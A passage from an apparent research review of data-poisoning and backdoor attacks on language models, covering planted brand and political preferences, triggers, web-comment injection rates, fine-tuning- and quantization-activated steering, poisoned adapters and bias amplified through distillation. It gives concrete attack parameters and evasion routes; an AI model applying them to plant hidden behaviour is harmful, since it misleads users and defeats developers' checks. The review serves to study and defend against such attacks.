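| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 64.8 | 97.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

The models differed greatly in how much they were affected, and size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Llama 2 was much less affected than the smaller one, but among the Qwen2.5 models, the 14-billion-parameter model was the most affected. Yi-1.5 barely changed, and its mentions of Tesla and Trump stayed below 10% even after five passes through the data instead of one.

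The same model could also respond very differently to different targets. Fu and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how often clean models already mention each target, but their own counts don't support this well. Clean models mentioned Starbucks at most three times in 8,552 answers and Tesla slightly more often, yet the attack gained an average of 34 points for Starbucks and only 16 for Tesla across all 22 models.

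The trigger may matter as much as the brand. When Fu and colleagues replaced the everyday question with a phrase unrelated to the conversation, the result for Tesla in Llama 3 rose from 5.6 to 93.6 points. A low score in the table can therefore mean that the model didn't learn the trigger, rather than that the brand is hard to insert. Without the trigger, most models seldom mentioned the target, but the larger Llama 2 still mentioned Starbucks about 16 points more often than its clean version did.

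Low scores at one stage of training also don't mean low scores at another. When Fu and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data instead of the ratings, Phi-2's average rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points, Llama 3's from 42.5 to 95.3 and Qwen1.5's from 81.9 to 96.7. The difference between the two losses may explain this. In fine-tuning, a model can fully fit a poisoned answer only by making every part of it, including the brand, more probable. DPO rewards any widening of the gap between two answers, which a model can achieve by making the rejected answer less probable, without learning to name the brand.

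#### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

For three of the models, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate $f$ rises roughly in a straight line with the poisoning rate $r$. For Tesla in Llama 3, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the number of mentions by about 4.2. The formula gives mentions in 0.25% of answers at a 1% poisoning rate and in 4.5% at a 3% rate, close to the measured 5.7%.

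Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. For this attack, their formula suggests the opposite, since it describes growth that starts slowly and speeds up later. Virtual Prompt Injection, by contrast, already had a large effect at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The formula also cannot hold at every poisoning rate, because for Trump in Llama 3 the fitted line predicts mentions in about 190% of answers at a rate of 3%.

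Successful insertion also made answers less helpful. GPT-4o-mini compared Qwen1.5's answers to 100 prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset. It rated the clean model's answers as more helpful than the preferred ones 58% of the time. For the poisoned versions with the trigger present, that rate was between 26% and 51%, depending on the target. Phi-2, which rarely mentioned the targets, showed no such drop.

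### Recommendations and links in newer models

A brand that turns up in answers about wrinkles is easy to notice, and an advertiser would gain more from a model that names the brand when someone is about to buy. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on newer models, using the phrase "fast food" as the trigger and a recommendation of McDonald's as the payload. An AI agent did nearly all the work, and a typical attack took about 21 minutes on one graphics card.

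The researchers mixed 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples with different numbers of poisoned ones. The table shows how often the models then recommended McDonald's.

| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 46% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31% | 82% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 98% | 99% |

Li and colleagues poisoned GPT-4o with 200 examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. Older attacks did about as well on the open models. With 100 examples, for instance, Virtual Prompt Injection succeeded 94% of the time on Llama 3.1. The test set had only 50 prompts, so a gap of five points means little. The agent made the attack more convenient and the prompts more natural-looking, but it didn't clearly improve the success rate.

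The results for ten examples are hard to interpret because the comparison includes several attacks but no clean model. Some of those recommendations might have appeared without an attack.

A brand's fame is an unreliable guide to how often an unpoisoned model recommends it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compares the brands that 102 unpoisoned models name with the ones they recommend. For running shoes, a model typically names Nike but recommends Brooks. The two answers differed in 26 of 42 product categories, and the recommended brands were mostly niche or specialist. An unpoisoned model might therefore recommend McDonald's less often than the brand's fame suggests.

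The same work traced the source of these preferences in three sets of open models whose makers had released a version after each training stage. In all three, the recommended brand shifted during DPO, although the DPO data contained almost no comparisons between brands. So a sudden change in a model's recommendations after preference training is not good evidence of poisoning.

An unfamiliar web address is easier to attribute to an attack. Wei and colleagues trained their models to add a link when the input is in a certain style, using general Alpaca instructions with a poisoning rate of 20%. They then tested the models on 200 customer support tickets, a task the training data hadn't covered. When the trigger was biblical style, every model added the link to at least 97% of its responses to tickets rewritten in that style, and to at most 2.5% (five of 200) of its responses to ordinary tickets.

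Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples was much less reliable. In Llama 3.1, it produced the link for only 11% of inputs in the style of Shakespeare and 2% of those in legal style. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the link being only a few tokens at the end of a long response, which means it contributes little to the loss. Giving the link more weight in the loss raised the rate for Shakespeare by 83 percentage points. Only someone who controls the training can change the loss, which fits their scenario of a dishonest model provider.

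Wei and colleagues also tried a hidden system prompt instead of training. With it, GPT-4 added the link for 90% of tickets in biblical style and none of the ordinary ones, while the smaller Phi-4 added it for only 31.5% of the biblical-style tickets. The model has to recognise the style and follow the rule, so this method tends to work better on more capable models.

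## Opinions planted in pretraining text from the web

An attacker who targets pretraining only needs to publish text that a web crawler might collect, but has much less control than someone who tampers with a smaller dataset. The developer decides which pages go into the corpus, filters remove most of what the crawler collects, and later training on clean conversations may weaken what the model learned from the planted text.

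### Product preferences with no trigger

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a planted preference survives that later training. They listed 50 pairs of competing products and picked a favourite in each pair at random. They also listed 50 factual comparisons and always planted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with one answer for each side. The researchers put 40 of these questions into the training data with the planted answer and kept the other ten for testing. In one training dialogue, a user asks whether Citroen or Renault has the better roadside assistance programmes, and the assistant names Citroen.

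The dialogues contain no trigger, so anyone who asks about the two brands may get the planted preference.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens) was poisoned. They then turned each model into a chatbot with clean instruction tuning and DPO. A real attacker wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations in those stages, so the researchers put the planted dialogues in the formats of five other chatbots.

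To measure the preference, they took a test question $x$ and two ready-made answers that differ only in which side they favour. The attack succeeds on that question if

$$\log p(y^{+} \mid x) > \log p(y^{-} \mid x),$$

where $y^{+}$ favours the planted side and $y^{-}$ the other. After both rounds of clean training, the poisoned models still chose the planted side more often than clean models did, on products and on facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

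This test counts a faint preference the same as a strong one, and it doesn't show how often the model would recommend the product in its own words. Zhang and colleagues also call an effect "persistent" if they can measure any difference from the clean model, which is a lenient standard.

The experiment also used a lot of poisoned text. Forty questions on each of 100 pairs make only 4,000 dialogues of a few dozen tokens each, so filling 100 million tokens means repeating each one hundreds of times. Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for a different attack, in which a trigger string makes the model write gibberish. That attack survived later training at a rate of 0.001%, but the experiment doesn't show whether a product preference would.

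One paper argues that an attacker could control 0.1% of a pretraining corpus through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the tokens in the corpus it considered, and an earlier estimate found that an attacker could edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia, which gives about 0.27% of the corpus. The opportunity looks smaller in Dolma 3, a newer open corpus, where Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents. The same edits would reach about 0.004% of its documents, although shares of documents and tokens aren't strictly comparable.

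### Are 250 documents enough for an opinion?

Attackers may need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

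Souly and colleagues trained models to output gibberish after a fixed trigger string. In smaller experiments, they also planted a switch from English to German and, during fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests. As in the main experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. None of these payloads is an opinion, and all depend on a token trigger. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive instruction tuning.

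Planting an opinion about a well-known subject may take more than 250 documents. An odd trigger string almost never appears in ordinary text, so adding more clean text doesn't change what the model learns about it. But a larger clean corpus contains more text about Joe Biden, and in Yan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary answers about Biden weakened the planted hostility.

Experiments with false facts also suggest that competing text matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about 52 simple facts. When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false and to over 55% when nine-tenths were. The total amount of training was fixed, so the number of false statements rose with their share, and the experiment can't separate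 the effects of the two. But false answers were rare at one-tenth even though the models were trained on more than a thousand false statements.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a finished 70-billion-parameter chatbot, on invented articles that treated a false claim as true. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, but only 2 to 12 times as much text, because their documents were longer. Claims that contradict basic science needed more. Fine-tuning a finished model isn't the same as pretraining one, so these numbers are only a rough guide to pretraining.

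Slocum and colleagues also found that attributing the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made little difference, so an attacker posting on the web may not need a respected source. Rewording the same text many times was enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model applied the claim in related tasks much more reliably if it had seen many different kinds of document.

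*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a political opinion. The team continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Chinese news articles scripted by the state, then gave it standard instruction tuning in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than a baseline model's almost 80% of the time. According to the team's project page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the baseline had only the instruction tuning, and 50% would mean no difference.

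So an opinion absorbed from news text can survive ordinary instruction tuning. But Llama 2 had seen little other Chinese text that might have offset the articles, and the tuning was in a different language from the test questions. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, though by less, so the slant of the articles explains only part of the shift. The articles weren't written with language models in mind, and Waight and colleagues point out that such influence resembles data poisoning but doesn't require anyone to intend it.

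### From a comment box to the corpus

All these experiments put the text directly into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in a comment section would get that far. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured}).$$

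- **Injectable.** Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora. They found comments on 3.4% of them.
- **Captured.** In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran a program that developers use to extract the main text from a page's code. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
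- **Not filtered.** They applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules against junk pages kept 28.8% of the pages, English-language filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together these filters kept 5.5%.

The result is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about $250 / 0.0013 \approx 190{,}000$ pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who could skip them would need to post only about $250 / (0.719 \times 0.055) \approx 6{,}300$ comments.

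These numbers could be too high or too low. The 3.4% includes pages where people need an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, 23% had a form that accepted posts without an account. Restricting the attack to those pages would lower the overall probability to about 0.03% and raise the number of pages to about 820,000. Graf and colleagues also didn't post on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. On the other hand, many of the pages that failed the English filters were presumably in other languages, which an attacker could avoid.

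A bigger problem is that the target of 250 comments may be too low. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is roughly 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text. Nobody has tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more. If it's the amount, the attacker would need over 8,000 comments to survive and would have to try about 6 million pages.

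The wording of a comment seems to have little effect on whether it survives filtering. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback about which earlier ones had survived, but survival didn't improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment is a small part of a page.

#### Why adverts didn't work

Adverts are a poor way to plant text in pretraining data, even though an attacker can pay to place them on thousands of sites at once. Crawlers usually download a page's code without running it, and at that point an advert is normally an empty slot that an ad network has yet to fill. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl.

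They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser so that the advert slots could fill. About three-quarters of the adverts appeared in frames from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained text on the page itself, but it was all automatic topic links from Google or stray code, and none of it was written by an advertiser. The study covered automatically placed adverts but not sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own pages.

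#### What rewriting does to planted text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Planted claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten pages, while gibberish survived in only 1.2%. In pages meant to plant a backdoor for harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger string survived only 6.7% of the time. Rewriting usually removes the odd strings that Souly and colleagues' attacks depend on, but keeps most plain statements of opinion. If a developer rewrote the whole corpus, the attacker would need about one and a half times as many comments for the same number of claims to survive.

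### How much was left after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues also trained models on the planted comparisons, using three of Zhang and colleagues' pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair and kept 20 for testing. Each run planted one preference in one model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. They again tested the models by comparing the probabilities of two answers with the company names swapped. A clean model gave the answer favoring the attacker's company a higher probability a little over half the time.

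Before instruction tuning, the shift depended heavily on how much poisoned text a model was trained on. The table below lists the approximate number of poisoned tokens, calculated from each model's size and poisoning rate, and the shift relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens read | Model size | Poisoning rate | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
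| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

In the first two rows and the last two, similar amounts of poison produced similar shifts, although one model's poisoning rate was ten times the other's. The middle two rows fit this pattern less well. The results suggest that Souly and colleagues' finding applies at least partly to product preferences, and that a larger clean corpus doesn't necessarily protect a model. These results don't contradict those on Biden, because web text contains few direct statements about whether Citroen or Renault is better on rough roads, so little of it conflicted with the planted answers.

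An attacker posting comments would need about 10,000 of them to survive to supply the 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model by 11 points. By the HalfLife estimate, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages, of which about 260,000 would have comments.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. "Share kept" is the shift after tuning divided by the shift before it.

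| Model size | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning | Share kept | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

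At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model ended up with a shift of 2 or 3 points whether the poisoning rate was 0.1% or 0.001%. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, a shift that small is hard to distinguish from noise.

The format of the planted text also mattered after tuning. The results above come from text laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text with no labels, which looks more like a real comment. Before tuning, the plain text worked about as well as the dialogue, shifting the largest model by 18.2 points. After tuning, the shift was 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest.

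It isn't clear why the larger models lost more of the preference. They may have learned more from the clean conversations. Or the preference may have remained but been tied to the format of the planted text. Graf and colleagues could have missed it in that case, because they tested each model in that format before tuning and in the chatbot's format afterwards. Testing the tuned models in both formats would check this.

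The format might also explain why Zhang and colleagues still found planted preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after DPO. They wrote their dialogues in five formats, which may have taught the models a preference that didn't depend on any one of them. The amount of poison can't be the reason, because they used about a million tokens per pair (100 million across 100 pairs), while Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens for a single pair at the 0.1% rate. The two teams also used different instruction-tuning data, so a fair comparison would need to vary the formats and the tuning data separately.

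## What happens when a steered model is fine-tuned, copied or compressed

Most people who deploy a language model fine-tune an open model, train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), or download a version that a volunteer has compressed to run on a laptop. A company can therefore end up with a steered model without handling the poisoned data. Further training on clean data usually weakens the steering, but distillation can strengthen it, and some attackers' models show no steering until someone fine-tunes or compresses them.

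### Further training on clean data

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways in which their positive spin could reach someone else's summariser. All three used BART and BBC articles.

- **A poisoned dataset.** The spun model summarised training articles that contained the trigger. The attacker kept the 79,960 summaries that were positive and close enough to the human ones, and added them to the 204,045 honest examples. The victim then trained a clean model on the mixture.
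- **A poisoned pretrained model.** The attacker spun BART before it had learned to summarise, using a different collection of news. The victim then trained it on clean summaries.
- **A poisoned summariser.** The victim downloaded a finished summariser with the spin and trained it further on clean summaries.

The last column compares each gain with that of the spun summariser used as it was.

| Model | Positive summaries with trigger | Gain over clean model, in points | Share of the direct gain |
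|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.2% | – | – |
| Spun summariser, no further training | 65.3% | 24.1 | 100% |
| Trained on the poisoned dataset | 53.7% | 12.5 | 52% |
| Poisoned pretrained model, then clean data | 47.6% | 6.4 | 27% |
| Poisoned summariser, then clean data | 44.8% | 3.6 | 15% |

The poisoned dataset worked best, but more than a quarter of the victim's examples carried the spin, so this doesn't test whether spin survives clean training. In the last row, clean training removed about 85% of the effect. The remaining 3.6 points are more than noise, given over 11,000 test articles, but they would have little effect on a politician's reputation. Graf and colleagues similarly found that clean instruction tuning removed most of a planted product preference from their larger models.

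Fine-tuning can also activate steering. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that start to advertise only after someone else fine-tunes them. During training, the attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning and optimises the model to advertise afterwards, while keeping the published version's behaviour normal. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will choose.

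As published, the two small models tested each included the advertising phrase in 0.3% of their answers. The table shows the rate after fine-tuning on four ordinary public datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Models without the planted behaviour stayed at 0.1% or below. Gloaguen and colleagues say the behaviour appears as long as it doesn't conflict with the user's training task, which may be why training on general instructions failed to activate it. Thousands of ordinary answers to everyday questions directly teach a model to answer without adverts, while maths problems teach it little about whether to include them.

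The attack also made the models worse. Phi-2's score on a test of school science questions fell from 76.3 to 66.5, and the Llama model's score on school maths problems fell from 6.9 to 3.5. Someone comparing several models might have rejected these two for that reason alone. But a user who fine-tunes a suspicious model on clean data to remove any steering could activate it instead.

### A few contractors and a teacher model

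*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, by Harsh Chaudhari and colleagues, studies an attacker who pays a few contractors at the vendors that supply instruction data to write slanted examples, which end up in the teacher model's training set. The attacker never directly accesses the victim's model or data. These vendors may employ thousands of remote contractors, and if anyone objects to an example, the contractor who wrote it can defend it as a matter of style.

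The attacker adds the examples once, has no control over training, and doesn't need to know what kind of model the teacher or student is. But the attacker does need some requests similar to those the student's developer will later send to the teacher. An attacker who works only on the teacher's data would have to guess what kind of requests those will be, which is easier for a common task such as summarising product reviews.

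The main experiments used a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 2 billion as the student. The teacher trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. It then answered 5,000 requests from 10 other tasks, and the student trained on those answers. The payload was an advert for an invented company called Gibble.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried two versions of the attack. In untargeted propagation, the attacker wanted adverts in as many kinds of answer as possible and spread 50 poisoned examples (0.5% of the teacher's data) across the student's ten tasks. In targeted propagation, the attacker wanted adverts in only one task and used 25 poisoned examples (0.25%), all summaries of product reviews. The table shows how often each model's answers contained the advert. Clean models never produced it.

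| Attack and test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, the student's ten tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted, tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Targeted, product reviews | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted, other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The targeted attack was so narrow that neither model advertised Gibble even in closely related tasks, such as summarising film reviews. A tester who didn't try product reviews would find nothing. The adverts also suited the context. When a customer complained that a glass product had broken and cut their feet, the student summarised the complaint accurately, then suggested looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping".

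Untargeted adverts were easier to spot. For example, when asked whether a man with blood on his hands would want to wash it off, the student correctly answered "True", then recommended a Gibble app for learning about germs.

#### How much the student amplifies the bias

In the targeted attack, the student's rate was 7.5 points higher than the teacher's. This difference could be due to chance, because the reported spread over three runs was about 10 points for the teacher and 7 for the student. But the student also had the higher rate, by 2 to 26 points, in all eight comparisons that Chaudhari and colleagues report with other models or payloads.

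The increase on unseen tasks is much clearer. Across five combinations of models and payloads, the student showed the bias about 6 to 29 times as often as its teacher. The ratio depends heavily on how rarely the teacher showed the bias. The 29-fold increase comes from a Qwen2 teacher that advertised in 1.6% of its answers and a Gemma 2 student that did so in 46.8%. The increases ranged from 26 to 45 percentage points.

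The student and teacher in that example come from different companies, so the bias doesn't need a shared starting model to spread. A phishing link, which leads to a fraudulent site, also spread from teacher to student. One of the student's answers summarised a complaint about a badly sized garment and gave the link for more information on returns. With the targeted attack, the link appeared in 82.8% of the teacher's answers and 92.2% of the student's.

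Opinions are harder to judge from these results because the team's organisation didn't allow experiments on political propaganda. The team used two harmless substitutes instead. One model set children's poems in the United States whatever the title (76.0% for the teacher, 89.0% for the student), and another added meat dishes to summaries of recipe reviews (46.8% for the teacher, 72.4% for the student). A bias without a fixed string can therefore grow in distillation. The results don't show whether hostility to a politician would grow in the same way, since a student's ordinary pretraining includes far more about well-known politicians than about Gibble.

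#### Why the student can be worse than its teacher

Chaudhari and colleagues explain this only briefly. Because the poisoned examples cover many tasks, the teacher puts adverts in its answers to many of the student's training requests, and the student generalises from these to new tasks.

A student model can see a much higher share of adverts in training than its teacher did. The teacher saw 50 adverts among about 10,000 examples. If it then advertised in 69% of the 5,000 answers used to train the student, the student saw about 3,500 answers with adverts and only 1,500 without. In that data, adding an advert looks like a normal part of answering. An attacker able to poison only 0.5% of the teacher's data would therefore have poisoned, in effect, more than two-thirds of the student's.

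Another result fits this explanation. A student that started from a model with no earlier instruction tuning inserted adverts in 50.6% of its answers on unseen tasks, compared with 36.6% for a student that started from an instruction-tuned model. The earlier tuning presumably included many answers without adverts.

This doesn't fully explain the targeted attack, where a student that only copied its data would advertise at the teacher's rate. The method of selecting tokens may have contributed. The main experiments always used the most probable next token, so a student that gave an advert a 60% probability would produce it every time. In a separate test, the gap between student and teacher was about 10 points with this method, and 5 and 8 points with two methods that pick randomly among the likely tokens. With 500 test answers, those gaps are too close to show how much the method mattered.

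#### Copying text or copying probabilities

The results so far come from text distillation, in which the student sees only the words that the teacher wrote. If $r_i$ is the teacher's token at position $i$ and $q$ is the student's probability for it, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log q(r_i).$$

In logit distillation, the student also learns from the words that the teacher considered but didn't write. Let $r_{ij}$ be the teacher's $j$-th most likely token at position $i$, and $P$ the teacher's probability for it. In its simplest form, the loss is

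$$-\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(r_{ij}) \log q(r_{ij}).$$

Suppose the teacher gives "Gibble" a probability of 40% at some point in an answer but outputs another word. In text distillation the student learns nothing about Gibble from that position, while in logit distillation it learns to give Gibble a probability of about 40% too. Logit distillation should therefore transmit a bias more faithfully.

In the experiments, logit distillation used the 128 most likely tokens. Compared with text distillation, it gave a rate of adverts 4.2 percentage points higher on the targeted task and 1.8 points higher on the untargeted attack's ten tasks, but 3.8 points lower on unseen tasks. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that logit distillation is probably better at passing on the bias, but all three differences are small and the lower rate on unseen tasks doesn't support that conclusion.

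### A preference that the answers never mention

A developer who searched the student's data for "Gibble" would find the adverts, but Chaudhari and colleagues' examples also got past several general filters. A teacher's preference can be even harder to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns or in which a judge model found any trace of the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that described an API as "A software intermediary."

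Students trained on these answers began to name the subject when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion. In earlier work on this effect, called subliminal learning, it largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, but here it often persisted. The table shows how often three students named the subject after training on 20,000 answers from Gemma 3. Students trained on answers from an unbiased teacher never named it.

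| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 96% | 12% |

The strength of the effect is hard to predict, since the student most affected by one subject was the least affected by the other. The test also consists of direct questions about favourites, so a high score doesn't show that the model would slant an ordinary answer about Reagan's economic policy.

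In these runs, all of the student's data came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of biased answers, not their number. A set of 5,000 answers with 2,000 biased ones worked as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for trigger strings. Draganov and colleagues' result suggests that a developer could weaken the effect by collecting answers from several unrelated teachers.

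### Adapters that carry more than their advertised skill

LoRA training adds a small set of weights to a model. People often share these weights as a separate file, called an adapter, which others can attach to their own copy of the model. An adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model.

Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after a quick check at most, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) points out that individual developers make most adapters, so an attacker who uploads a poisoned copy of a useful one has a good chance of attracting downloads.

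Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, hid steering in two Llama 2 adapters, one for programming and one for mathematics. One payload made answers about Joe Biden more negative, and the other put the name "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. The poisoned examples equalled 1% to 2% of the adapter's ordinary training data. The adapters kept their programming and mathematics skills, and few people who download a coding adapter would test it with questions about Biden.

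They then merged each steered adapter with a clean one, as users do to combine skills, and also attached it to the chat version of Llama 2, a model it wasn't made for. GPT-3.5 scored how positive the answers about Biden were, from 0 to 100. The table shows how far that score fell compared with clean adapters used the same way.

| Steered adapter | Where it was used | Fall in Biden score | Answers naming Amazon |
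|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 2 | 44 | 92.5% |
| Mathematics | Merged with a clean coding adapter | 33 | 80% |
| Mathematics | Llama 2 chat | 21 | 60% |
| Coding | Llama 2 | 43 | 85% |
| Coding | Merged with a clean mathematics adapter | 18 | 55% |
| Coding | Llama 2 chat | 14 | 15% |

Merging weakened the steering but didn't remove it, and the move to the chat model weakened it further. The coding adapter's steering carried over worst, but so did its usefulness. Even the clean version made the chat model slightly worse at programming, so a user would have had no reason to keep it. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that Liu and colleagues used only about 40 test questions, so small differences in the table mean little. The tests also used Llama 2, which is now an old model.

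### Steering that appears after compression

Large models need a lot of memory, so people who run them on their own machines usually compress them first. The common method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Many slightly different models round to the same compressed one, so a model can behave normally at full precision but give steered answers once it is compressed.

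Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, using Shu's McDonald's examples. At full precision, their altered version of Gemma 2B named McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers to 1,500 instructions. After compression, the rate rose to between 65.9% and 74.7%, depending on the format. Safety training did not protect Phi-3-mini, whose rate rose from 0.27% to as much as 72.3%. At full precision, the altered Phi-3-mini scored 70.6 on MMLU, compared with 70.7 for the original, so a public leaderboard wouldn't have revealed the attack.

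The formats in that experiment use simple rounding, which users can do themselves. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a widely used family of formats with a more complicated rounding method. At full precision, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters mentioned McDonald's in less than 1% of its answers. When the attack targeted a single format, the compressed model's rate was 48.5% in the smallest format and between 78% and 87% in the four larger ones. A single altered model could also cover nine formats, with rates from 24% to 86%.

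GGUF compression takes more computing, so a third party often does it and uploads the result for others to use. *Mind the Gap* reports over 70,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face and more than 100 million downloads through popular software. A volunteer could therefore compress a model that passed every test and unknowingly distribute a steered one to people who have never seen the original.

The attack works better on some compression formats than others. The same group tested it on a small Qwen2.5 model, targeting three formats separately. After compression, the model named McDonald's in 40.2% of its answers in a GGUF format, but in only 1.3% and 1.1% in two formats from other families. Those two formats are still vulnerable to other uses of the method, which made models write much less secure code in both.

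The practical advice from the 2024 work is to test the compressed model that will be deployed. To detect steering, the tests have to include open-ended questions about brands and public figures, because benchmark scores alone wouldn't reveal it.

Adapters need the same care. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made adapters that pass a check on the full-precision model but change certain decisions once the user compresses that model. The attacker never touches the model itself. The adapters changed labels and choices of tool, not opinions. In one case, an adapter labelled negative financial news as neutral. The researchers recommend testing an adapter on the exact compressed model it will run with, and repeating the test whenever the compression settings change.

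## Finding poisoned examples before training

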